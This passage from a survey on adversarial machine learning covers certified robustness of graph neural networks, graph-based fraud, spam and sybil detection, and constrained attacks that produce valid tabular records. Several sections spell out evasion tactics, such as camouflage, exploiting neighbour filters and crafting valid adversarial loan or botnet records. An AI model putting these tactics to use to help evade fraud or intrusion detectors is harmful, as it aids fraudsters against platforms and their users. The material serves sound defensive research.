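Even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node, the method certified some predictions, and it certified more for GNNs than for a network that ignores links. At small budgets, it certified nearly all the predictions that withstood the best attack, but at larger budgets it certified far fewer of them.

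Changed labels are easier to handle because they do not change the kernel. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) needed no approximation in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, so for an infinitely wide network their method can always determine whether an attack could succeed. They also certified the whole test set at once. Certifying nodes separately overstates the damage because it allows a different set of false labels for each node, while a real attacker must choose one set before training.

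On a small social network, one false label halved the accuracy of a GCN. On every dataset, though, most architectures reached a plateau at medium attack budgets, where additional false labels did little harm. Nobody had seen this plateau in tests with ordinary attacks.

The 2026 certificate by Gosch, Chen and colleagues extends these methods to cover poisoned links as well as labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends them to groups of models that train on separate parts of the data and vote.

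### Bounds on average robustness

Abbahaddou studies expected robustness, which concerns average rather than worst-case damage. His bound for attacks on node features depends on how close the GNN's weight matrices are to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix preserves lengths, so it cannot amplify a change to its input. With other matrices, amplification can compound across layers. His model GCORN pushes the weights of a GCN towards orthonormality during training. A second method, RobustCRF, adjusts a trained model's predictions so that similar inputs get similar outputs, without changing the model itself.

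As with RS-Pool, a low average does not rule out a rare harmful change, so neither method gives a certificate.

### How far certificates fall short of attacks

For changed features, most nodes can be proved either robust or vulnerable. With 12 changes on Citeseer and ordinary training, Zügner and Günnemann certified 17% of nodes as robust and proved about two thirds vulnerable, leaving about a sixth undecided.

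The gap is much wider for links. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* also used smoothing to certify its models on Citeseer, against three added or five deleted links. Its attacks changed a number of links equal to 10% to 25% of the test nodes' links, or roughly 35 to 90 if the graph has about 2,100 papers. Three additions are less than a tenth of that. This comparison somewhat understates the certificates' strength, since they cover the case where all three additions hit one node, whereas 90 changes spread over some 200 test nodes average less than one per node.

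Against three added links, the smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy of 1.7%, and GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD had 69.1%. However, the smoothing noise deleted 60% of the links and added each missing link with a probability of 1%, so an average Citeseer paper would keep one or two real neighbours and gain about 20 false ones. A model that still classifies 72% of papers correctly under those conditions is probably relying mostly on their words, so much of its certified robustness to changed links may come from making little use of links.

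## Fraud, spam and fake-account detection on graphs

A fraudster on a review site or social network can open accounts, write reviews, make purchases and link to almost anyone, but has much less control over the links other people make. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) point out in *FRAUDAR* that a fake account can follow anyone, but a customer who buys fake followers cannot easily get genuine ones. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that attackers in finance also often work through legitimate channels.

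These limits rule out many of the link changes that Nettack and Metattack make, but fraudsters can still camouflage themselves. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of camouflage in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*. Feature camouflage makes the fraud look ordinary, for example with review text written by a language model. Relation camouflage links the fraud to ordinary accounts or reviews, for example when a fraudster posts regular reviews alongside the fake ones.

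Suppose a detector gives each review a suspicion score between 0 and 1, averages it with the scores of linked reviews, and flags any average of 0.5 or more. A fake review scores 0.9 and is linked to two other fakes with the same score. If the spammer rewrites the text so that the review scores only 0.4, the average is still 0.73, and the review is flagged. If the spammer instead leaves the text alone and adds links to honest reviews that score 0.1, the review needs four such links to avoid being flagged, which bring the average down to 0.44. A spammer who does both needs only two honest links, which give an average of 0.48.

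### Dense blocks of bought links

Someone who sells followers has to deliver many links from a limited number of accounts to a limited number of customers. This creates an unusually dense block in the graph, and FRAUDAR searches for such blocks. It scores a set $S$ of accounts and the items they link to as

$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)},$$

where the sum covers every link from an account $i$ to an item $j$ within the set, and $d_j$ is the total number of links that item $j$ receives. Links to very popular items count for less, because those items attract many honest users. FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the least suspicious node, and returns the highest-scoring set it finds along the way. This set always has at least half the best possible score.

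Camouflage cannot lower the score of a fraud block. Suppose ten fake accounts all follow the same five customers, each of whom also has ten honest followers. The block has 50 links and 15 nodes, and each customer has 20 followers, so the score is $50/(15\log 25) \approx 1.04$. If every fake account then follows 20 celebrities, the score stays the same, because the new links lie outside the block and each customer still has 20 followers. If links were weighted by how many accounts the follower follows, rather than by how many followers the customer has, this camouflage would lower the score from 1.45 to 0.98.

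The guarantee on the search also limits how much fraud can stay hidden. If $m_0$ fake accounts serve $n_0$ customers, and at least a share $\lambda$ of each customer's links are fake, the block can contain at most

$$2\,(m_0+n_0)\;g(\hat S)\,\log\!\left(\frac{m_0}{\lambda}+5\right)$$

links, where $\hat S$ is the set that FRAUDAR returned. Suppose $\hat S$ scores 0.2, and 50 fake accounts serve 200 customers who get half their links from them. The limit is about 465 links, or nine per account, out of 10,000 possible links. With 500 fake accounts, the limit rises to about 1,940 links if the other numbers stay the same. An attacker can therefore hide more fraud by using more accounts and giving each one less to do. The limit is also looser on graphs that contain dense honest communities, and FRAUDAR may return one of those communities instead of the fraud.

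Hooi and colleagues first tested FRAUDAR on simulated fraud, adding 200 fake users and 200 fraudulent products to a sample of Amazon reviews. When at least 4% of the possible links between these users and products were present, FRAUDAR's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 with every kind of camouflage the researchers tried.

FRAUDAR found signs of real fraud in a 2009 Twitter graph with 41.7 million users. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible links present. In a random sample from the block, 41% of the followers had tweeted ads for one of two follower-buying services. Reviewers who did not know which accounts came from the block judged 57% of the sampled followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. Most of the accounts that posted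 these ads had stayed online for seven years.

### Spammers who use trusted accounts

Sparser fraud is harder to find this way. *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes real campaigns whose organisers pay genuine, highly rated reviewers to post fake reviews. These reviewers form a large, sparsely linked network. Their reviews are more spread out over time and get past spam filters more often.

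Trusted reviewers are also worth more to a spammer. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, measured a spammer's success by the estimated gain in revenue, using figures from marketing research on Yelp. For a product $v$, the gain is

$$\mathrm{PE}(v) = 0.035\,\Delta r_v + 0.036\,\Delta e_v,$$

where $\Delta r_v$ is the change in the product's average rating and $\Delta e_v$ is the change in its average rating from "elite" reviewers, whom the site recognises for frequent, high-quality reviews. Both changes count only the fake reviews that the detector misses.

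Suppose a restaurant has 20 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, including two elite reviews that average 3. Two fake five-star reviews from elite accounts raise the overall average by 0.14 and the elite average by 1, for a gain of about 0.041. Ten five-star reviews from new accounts raise only the overall average, by 0.5, for a gain of 0.018. If a spammer posts all twelve and the detector catches only the ten from new accounts, it has caught 83% of the spam but missed the two reviews that produce the larger gain.

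In the simulations, too, raising the share of spam caught from zero to 80% hardly reduced the spammer's gain for most detectors. Each detector also had weaknesses that a spammer could learn. On reviews from Chicago, FRAUDAR limited one strategy to a gain of 1.42 across 30 products, but allowed a gain of 4.90 from a strategy designed to avoid dense blocks. Choosing elite accounts at random worked just as well for the spammer. The other four detectors allowed a gain of about 4.9 from every strategy that used elite accounts.

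Nash-Detect, their solution, combines the five detectors with weights $q$ and trains them against a simulated spammer who mixes five strategies with weights $p$:

$$\min_q \max_p \sum_{v} \max\{0,\, \mathrm{PE}(v; p, q)\}.$$

In each round, the spammer picks a strategy for every target product and posts fake reviews. The combined detector then removes the 1% of reviews it scores as most suspicious. After that, the spammer gives more weight to the strategies that gained the most, and the detector gives more weight to the methods that would have caught the most harmful reviews it missed.

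When spammers used new accounts, they gained less on average against Nash-Detect than against any single detector on two of three Yelp datasets. FRAUDAR did better on the third because the test accounts included more reviewers with over 100 reviews, and their fake reviews formed large dense blocks. Training against a mixture of attack strategies protects only against similar ones, and Dou, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a real spammer might use a different strategy.

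### Filtering neighbours by learned similarity

CARE-GNN, the detector that Dou, Liu and colleagues built to resist camouflage, filters out misleading neighbours before averaging the rest. Earlier filters compared features directly, which works poorly on their Yelp data. Linked reviews by the same user nearly always had the same label, spam or genuine, while linked reviews that gave a product the same star rating rarely did. Yet average feature similarity was almost the same for both kinds of link, at 0.83 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1.

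CARE-GNN instead trains a small network to predict from a node's features whether it is fraudulent, and compares the predictions for linked nodes:

$$S(v,u) = 1 - \big|\tanh(\mathrm{MLP}(h_v)) - \tanh(\mathrm{MLP}(h_u))\big|.$$

Here $h_v$ holds the current features of node $v$, and MLP is the small network. For each type of link, CARE-GNN keeps only a share of each node's neighbours, choosing the most similar ones. This share starts at half and changes in steps of 0.02 during training. It goes up if the kept neighbours of known fraudsters have become more similar to them since the last pass, and down otherwise. CARE-GNN also uses the final share to weight each type of link.

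The table shows AUC, in per cent, with 40% of the nodes labelled. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random fraudulent node above a random honest one. GraphConsis is an earlier fraud detector that samples neighbours by their features.

| Model | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 52.5 | 74.3 |
| GraphConsis | 62.1 | 85.5 |
| CARE-GNN | 75.7 | 89.7 |

On Yelp, the GCN did little better than guessing. On Amazon, CARE-GNN's small network alone did about as well as the whole model, so the links added little.

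These experiments test CARE-GNN on the camouflage already in the data, not against a spammer who knows about the filter. The earlier example suggests how such a spammer could use the filter to evade detection. Suppose the filter compares suspicion scores and keeps the closest half of each review's neighbours. This works well against relation camouflage alone, because the fake review at 0.9 keeps both of its fake neighbours and only one of the four honest ones, giving an average of 0.7. But if the spammer has also lowered the review's own score to 0.4, the honest neighbours at 0.1 are closer to it than the fakes at 0.9. The filter then keeps the two honest neighbours and drops the two fakes, so the average falls to 0.2, compared with 0.48 without a filter.

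### Organised gangs

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) attacked the fraud detectors CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA by adding fake nodes to hide a whole group of fraudsters at once. The fraud cases were real, but the researchers formed the groups from shared features of the records, such as fake reviews or tweets of false news articles by the same user. For a graph of medical insurance claims, the insurer's experts chose the groups. The fake nodes and their links were simulated.

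Most injection attacks add nodes one at a time and give each the same number of links. The MonTi attack creates all its fake nodes together. It selects promising nodes near the target group, then a transformer processes the group, the selected nodes and the planned fake nodes together. MonTi uses the output to set the fake nodes' features and score every possible link from them. Each fake node gets at least one link to a group member, and the remaining links go wherever the scores are highest, so some fake nodes get many more than others.

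The table shows the percentage of fraudulent group members that each detector labelled honest, before and after the attack. MonTi computed its changes on a GCN surrogate, without access to the detectors.

| Detector | News, before | News, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after | Insurance, before | Insurance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 88.4 | 29.8 | 55.6 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
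| PC-GNN | 55.6 | 89.4 | 59.1 | 94.2 | 16.2 | 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 | 41.3 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 27.3 |

Filtering neighbours did not protect CARE-GNN or PC-GNN on the first two graphs. Using a surrogate more like the detector could make the attack look weaker than it was. On Yelp, CARE-GNN missed 31.9% of the fraud when MonTi used another copy of CARE-GNN as its surrogate, and 55.6% when it used a plain GCN. For PC-GNN, the figures were 69.9% and 94.2%. Neighbour filters may give the attack poor gradients, as did some of the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues broke. Testing only the matching surrogate would have overestimated the robustness of both detectors by about 24 percentage points.

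Larger groups seemed much easier to hide. On the news graph, CARE-GNN's error rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for groups of at most ten nodes, counting neighbours, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those with more than 1,000. However, under the budget formula, the smallest groups got one fake node and the largest at least 50, so the comparison does not separate the effect of group size from that of a bigger attack.

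The budgets were also generous. On Yelp, MonTi added an average of 25 fake reviews and 2,120 links per group, while the groups averaged about five reviews. A real spammer could not choose links one by one, as MonTi does, although a single review could create many links because the graph links it to every review that gives the same product the same rating. On the insurance graph, where the average budget was 19 claims and 130 links, the attack had much less effect on CARE-GNN and PC-GNN.

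### Fake accounts and random walks

A sybil is a fake account created to gain influence. One way to find sybils is to start from accounts known to be real and follow random links for a few steps. If few links connect real users to sybils, these random walks will rarely reach a sybil. SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, scores each account by the probability that a short walk ends there, divided by the account's number of links. Accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The walk has to be short because, after enough steps, every account has the same score.

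Suppose 1,000 real users have ten links each, 100 sybils also have ten each, and only 20 links join the two groups. The sybils have 9.1% of all link ends. If walks mix well within each group, a ten-step walk from a real user ends at a sybil only 1.8% of the time, about a fifth of the sybils' share of link ends. Now suppose each sybil has 20 links, all to real users, who still have ten links each. The sybils then have 16.7% of the link ends, and a ten-step walk ends at one of them 16.7% of the time, so SybilRank can no longer tell the groups apart.

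SybilRank was useful at Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, because fake accounts had few links to real users. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti inspected after user complaints.

Sybils on Renren, then China's largest social network, behaved differently. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied about 660,000 sybils that the company had caught. More than 70% had no links to other sybils. The largest connected group had 63,541 sybils, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to real users. Commercial tools, one of which cost $37, helped the sybils' owners find popular users, who were more likely to accept requests from strangers.

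An attacker can also buy accounts that already have links to honest users. Cao and colleagues cite a report that 1.5 million fake or compromised Facebook accounts were for sale in February 2010. These documented attacks used bought accounts, paid reviewers and friend requests, and none required a surrogate model or gradients.

Friend requests leave evidence that the attacker cannot easily remove. Renren users accepted 26% of requests from fake accounts (sybils), compared with 79% of requests from normal users, so a sybil needs about 385 requests to make 100 friends. Yang and colleagues built a detector from the acceptance rate, the frequency of requests and the number of links among an account's friends. On 1,000 sybils and 1,000 normal accounts, fixed thresholds on these measures caught 98.7% of the sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users. Renren used an adaptive version to ban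 about 100,000 accounts within six months. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes Facebook's SybilEdge, which also uses whom new accounts contact and how those people respond. Its AUC was above 0.9 even for accounts that had sent only a few requests.

The random walk can also be partly repaired. *Íntegro* (2015) addresses the problem that attackers can befriend many real users, which breaks the assumption behind SybilRank. The system predicts which real users are likely to accept fake friends and gives their links less weight before the random walk begins, so walks seldom pass through those users to reach a sybil (Boshmaf, 2016). This depends on predicting the victims correctly, so an attacker who can befriend users that the system considers careful may still evade detection.

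### Hiding attacks in network traffic

An intruder in a computer network can also create ordinary links. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) studied E-GraphSAGE, a detector that represents each network endpoint as a node and each flow, or exchange of traffic, as a link. It classifies the links as benign or malicious, using features such as the duration of the flow and the number of bytes sent.

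The simulated attacker controls a compromised machine and knows that the company uses a GNN, but cannot see its settings or predictions. The attacker cannot edit the graph directly and can only generate more traffic. The experiments added three kinds of traffic to recorded data from botnets and other attacks:

- **Benign flows from compromised machines to random endpoints.** These did the most damage in nearly all cases, with at most 20 added flows.
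- **Malicious flows from compromised machines to random endpoints.** Detection often fell at first and then rose as the number of flows grew, because the extra attacks formed a pattern that was easier to recognise.
- **Benign flows from new endpoints.** These had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100 endpoints.

Galli and colleagues then used adversarial training, running 100 passes on normal data and another 100 with extra benign flows added. They made these flows by copying real ones and moving both ends to endpoints with very few links. This trained the detector not to classify malicious traffic as harmless because of unfamiliar benign connections around it.

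Adversarial training helped most on a botnet called Menti, raising the average detection rate from 0.027 to 0.926 when the attacker added benign flows. This average covers only the attacked graphs, since both versions detected every Menti flow when there was no attack. Across the dataset's five botnets, adversarial training also slightly raised the average F1-score on clean traffic, from 0.959 to 0.962.

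Menti gave the best result of 13 cases, and the training flows closely resembled the most damaging attack. The simulated attacker chose destinations at random and did not adapt to the new detector. Even so, a few ordinary connections had been enough to hide nearly all of Menti's traffic from the original detector, although the attacker could not delete any links.

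## Attacks on tabular models that produce valid records

An intruder can hide botnet traffic from a graph detector just by sending more ordinary traffic, which is always valid. Attacks on tabular models, by contrast, usually change the numbers in the columns directly, and most combinations of numbers do not describe a possible loan, payment or website. An attack that ignores this produces mostly invalid records, as the image attack HopSkipJump did on network traffic.

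### Writing the rules down

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, devised a small language for feasibility constraints. A basic rule either compares two arithmetic expressions or requires a column to take one of a list of values. Larger rules combine these with "and" or "or". Expressions can also refer to the original record, so rules can limit how a column changes. For example, a date of birth must equal its original value, and the number of network connections may only rise.

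If $\Omega$ is the set of rules and $\models$ means "satisfies", the attacker may choose any change $\delta$ to the record $x$ from

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \models \Omega\}.$$

A one-hot category needs two rules: each of its columns must be 0 or 1, and the columns must add up to 1.

A yes-or-no validity check gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, so Simonetto and colleagues turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation. In the table, $\tau$ is a tiny positive number.

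| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\, a - b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\, a - b + \tau)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b \rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of $v_1, \dots, v_k$ | the smallest $\lvert a - v_i \rvert$ |
| Both of two rules | the sum of their penalties |
| Either of two rules | the smaller of their penalties |

A web address that contains "http", for instance, must also contain a slash, so either the count of "http" is 0 or the count of slashes is at least 1. An address with one "http" and no slash violates both conditions by 1, so its penalty is 1. Adding a slash or removing the "http" reduces the penalty to 0.

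One of their datasets comes from the loan company Lending Club. Its rules include 19 columns that the attacker cannot change, 94 range limits and ten relations between columns. One relation links the monthly instalment $I$ to the loan $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. Suppose an attack cuts the loan to 9,000 because the model favours small loans. The instalment should then be 298.93, so a record that still has 332.14 is invalid, with a penalty of 33.21. If the attack instead kept the loan at 10,000 and extended the term to 60 months, the instalment would have to be 222.44.

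The rule still lets the attacker set three of the four columns freely. It may not protect the model at all, and could even help the attacker if the model also scores a low instalment favourably.

Altering a record can change its correct label even if the record remains valid. For example, reducing the amount of a loan can make it safer. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed in 2025, only six considered this.

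Far more of those studies dealt with validity, though often only in part. Of these, 38 enforced types and ranges, 33 respected limits on which features could change, and 28 handled relations between columns, but only 13 did all three.

### Where the rules come from

Domain experts wrote the rules in 14 of the 19 studies that enforced relations explicitly. Some rules are facts about the technology, such as the 1,500-byte maximum size of a network packet. Others are closer to guesses. Simonetto and colleagues limited each feature in the loan data to its range in the training set, but a real applicant could request a larger loan than any in that set.

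A missing rule makes a model look weaker than it is, because the test can count impossible records as successful attacks. A false rule makes it look stronger, because it excludes changes that a real attacker could make. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) used four expert rules for a dataset of bank customers, including one that students are unmarried and no older than 35. This held for 99.8% of the records, but a married student could still open an account.

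Experts are not always available, so Ben-Tov and colleagues extracted rules from the data with a database tool called FastADC. It looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never hold together for a pair of records. For loans, one such rule might be

$$\neg\big(R = R' \;\wedge\; T = T' \;\wedge\; L < L' \;\wedge\; I > I'\big),$$

which means that if two loans have the same rate and term, the smaller loan cannot have the higher instalment. To check a changed record, the attack compares it with records from the training data.

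Suppose one of those records is a loan of 9,500 on the same terms, with an instalment of 315.54. The attacker's loan of 9,000 with an instalment of 332.14 breaks the rule. But a loan of 9,600 with an instalment of 332.14 passes, although the formula requires 318.86. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each column only with the same column in another record to keep the search manageable, so their mined rules could express orderings like this one but not the formula.

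The evaluation measured the completeness and soundness of each set of mined rules. Completeness is the share of genuine test records that satisfy every rule. Soundness is how often the rules detect the violation when a valid record is altered to break one of the expert rules. The table shows results for the bank data, including those for Valiant's algorithm, an older method that keeps only rules with no exceptions in the training data.

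| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The attacks used the medium set because it had the best balance, but it still rejects more than a tenth of genuine customers and misses a quarter of the deliberate violations. The soundness figures also depend on the four expert rules, including the doubtful one about students.

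Another approach is to train a generative model on real records and hope that its output follows the same rules. Thirteen of the reviewed studies used this approach at least in part, mostly with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce records that another cannot distinguish from real ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke known rules. A later method adds a step that repairs records that break linear rules. However, the one study that compared several generative attacks found most of them weaker than the best gradient or search methods.

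### Changing the record or the thing behind it

A tabular model often classifies a summary of an object, such as a program, a website or a minute of network traffic. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish attacks on the summary (the feature space) from attacks on the object itself (the problem space). Software can compute the features of an Android app, but usually nobody can go backwards from a list of features to a working app. They call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

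An attack on a real object has to meet four requirements. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the object must still work as intended afterwards, so malware must still be harmful. The object should look genuine to a person who inspects it. The change must also remain after any cleaning step that runs before the model. For example, an attacker might add unused permissions to an app, but a filter that deletes them would undo the change.

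Changing a real object usually alters more features than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. For example, if the lender's software uses the loan formula to calculate the instalment, an applicant who enters a smaller loan also lowers the instalment. Applicants then cannot break the formula, so it constrains only attacks that edit the columns directly.

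Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded both the well-known malware detector DREBIN and a version hardened against such attacks, even though the modified apps had to remain working programs. Generating each new app took a few minutes on average.

Attacks on features remain useful because they work across many fields, whereas attacks on real objects need separate tools for each field. Results from feature attacks apply to real objects only to the extent that the rules for valid records describe what those objects can do.

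### FENCE

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, kept the record valid at every step of a gradient attack. They sorted columns that depend on each other into families, each with one representative column. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every column the attacker can change, and pick the column with the largest one.
2. If that column belongs to a family, change the representative and recalculate the others from it. Otherwise, change the column alone.
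3. If a change to a family takes the record beyond the distance limit, halve the change until the record fits.
4. Stop when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In the loan example, the loan would be the representative, and the attack would recalculate the instalment each time it changed the loan.

The first test used recorded traffic from the Neris botnet. The model's input had 756 columns summarising each minute of traffic by port, a number that identifies the type of service. The attacker could only add connections. When the attack added connections on a port, it also updated that port's totals, minimums and maximums. It succeeded on 99% of the records at a distance of 16. In one case, it needed 12 extra connections of 87 packets each, which the attacker could send without disrupting the botnet.

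The second test used web domains that computers in a large company had contacted. FENCE changed the model's answer for 98.3% of 412 malicious domains at a distance of 20. An ordinary image attack also reached 98%, but its records were numerically inconsistent. In one, a single computer had made 233.56 connections, but the average per computer was 59.94.

Chernikova and Oprea then ran the image attack and repaired its records afterwards. Only two of the 412 repaired records still fooled the model. An evaluator who relied on this method would have put the model's robustness at over 99%, even though FENCE could defeat it almost every time.

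FENCE guarantees validity only under the rules programmed into it. One of its successful records for a malicious domain raised the registration age from 349 to 3,616. If these are days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years or buy an old domain. Chernikova and Oprea note that the column can be locked if changing it would be too difficult or expensive. Experts must also define the families and update functions for each new application.

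### Constrained projected gradient descent

Simonetto and colleagues wanted an attack that needed only a list of rules. They started with PGD, which changes every modifiable column slightly at each step. On the loan data, PGD fooled a neural network on 22.2% of the rejected applications, but none of the records it produced was valid. They then used a mathematical solver to find a valid record near each result. This made 2.4% of the records valid, and the network classified all of those correctly.

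Their constrained version, C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that the attack tries to raise:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta,\, \omega).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of the model $h$ on the correct label $y$. Some rules have penalties that are hard to optimise with gradients, so C-PGD leaves those penalties out of the sum and applies a repair step after each move.

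This approach lets the attack trade validity against fooling the model, so it can produce records that fool the model slightly more but are slightly invalid and therefore useless. On the loan data, C-PGD satisfied the rules for 61.7% of the applications and fooled the network for 22.0%, but did both for only 9.9%.

On botnet traffic, the attack never produced a valid record that fooled the model. That dataset has 360 relations between columns, and each adds a term to the attack's objective. Simonetto and colleagues found that the gradients of these terms pointed in different and sometimes opposite directions, so the attack made little progress.

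### Evolutionary search with MoEvA2

Their other attack, MoEvA2, uses no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate records and tries to lower three numbers at once:

$$g_1 = h(x'), \qquad g_2 = \|x' - x\|_p, \qquad g_3 = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x',\, \omega).$$

The first is the probability the model assigns to the class the attacker wants to escape, such as "reject". The second is the distance from the original record $x$ to the candidate $x'$, and the third is the total violation.

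The search starts with copies of the original record, which is valid. In each generation, it mixes the columns of pairs of candidates and makes random changes to columns the attacker controls. It then selects which candidates to keep, giving priority to those that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one.

Suppose candidate A has a rejection probability of 0.45, a distance of 0.10 and no violations. It dominates candidate B, which has 0.60, 0.20 and no violations, because A is lower on the first two measures and equal on the third. A does not dominate candidate C, which has 0.30, 0.10 and a violation of 0.05, because C has a lower rejection probability. C is invalid, but its offspring may be both valid and misclassified. Because MoEvA2 never adds the three numbers together, users don't have to decide how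 much violation to accept in exchange for a lower probability.

MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.5% of the loan applications and all of the botnet records, compared with 9.9% and none for C-PGD against the same networks. The 360 relations therefore stopped the gradient attack but did not make the botnet detector safe.

The main drawback of MoEvA2 is the number of predictions it needs. In a later comparison, it ran for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each, which took about 10,000 predictions for every record it attacked. A lender could block such a search by limiting the number of applications per person, unless the attacker ran it on a surrogate model.

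### Tree models

Many tabular classifiers are decision trees or groups of trees, such as random forests. A tree compares column values with thresholds, for example by approving an application if the income is above 50,000 euros. Adding one euro to an income of 48,000 does not change the output, so the gradient there is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. A random forest averages many trees, but its output is still flat almost everywhere, so a gradient attack cannot tell which way to change the input.

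A search can try an income of 50,100 and look at the result. MoEvA2, a search that needs only the model's scores, produced valid adversarial records for random forests on all four datasets, succeeding on 41.5% of the loan applications, 39.3% of the malware, 31.9% of the phishing addresses and 5.4% of the botnet records. An older random forest attack, which ignored the rules for valid records, succeeded on 8.5% of the phishing addresses and none of the other records.

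On the loan and botnet data, MoEvA2 did far worse against forests than against neural networks. The forests may be more robust, but their flat output also makes the search harder. If most small changes leave the score the same, the search has no basis for picking out the candidates that are closer to succeeding.

Attackers can also avoid the problem by using a neural network as a surrogate. Chernikova and Oprea used a neural network to compute adversarial records, then tested them on a random forest that detects malicious domains. The forest misclassified 51.7% of them when the training data had equal numbers of malicious and harmless domains, and 94.8% when harmless domains outnumbered malicious ones by 50 to 1.

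Some search methods need even less information than MoEvA2. Dyrmishi and colleagues list tabular versions of two image attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary, which use only the predicted class. Other methods use a general optimiser that accepts constraints directly but slows down when there are many columns.

### CAPGD and CAA

C-PGD's poor results might have come from its settings rather than from its use of gradients. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found several faults in C-PGD, including a fixed schedule that reduced the step size whether or not the attack was going well. With the ten steps they allowed, each step is a tenth the size of the one before, so the first accounts for about 90% of the total step size.

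Their new attack, CAPGD, starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and reviews its progress at set points. It halves the step if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the moves since the last review. It also halves the step if the highest loss so far has not improved and the previous review left the step unchanged. Each move also continues partly in the direction of the one before:

$$z = P\big(x_k + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_k)\big), \qquad x_{k+1} = R\Big(P\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)\Big).$$

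Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss minus the penalties and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $P$ brings the record back within the distance limit. The repair step $R$ then recalculates every column that a formula determines, such as the instalment. Because the repair comes last, it can push the record slightly beyond the limit, so a final check is necessary.

CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. The second run helps when the first gets stuck among invalid records. Across all tests, C-PGD found valid adversarial versions of 132 records. CAPGD found them for the same 132 and more than 6,000 others.

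Without its repair step, CAPGD reduced one model's accuracy on the loan data to only 30.4%, compared with 6.3% for the full attack. The repair step made no real difference on the phishing and medical data, perhaps because their rules contain fewer formulas that fix a column exactly. The adaptive step size helped in more cases. Without it, a model for predicting deaths in intensive care had 42.3% accuracy under attack instead of 10.2%.

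CAPGD still failed completely on the botnet data. The second attack, CAA, therefore runs CAPGD first and then runs MoEvA2 on the records that CAPGD could not turn into valid adversarial examples. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for several neural networks designed for tabular data. It covers only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as rejected loans, and invalid records count as failed attacks.

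| Data and model | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
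| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
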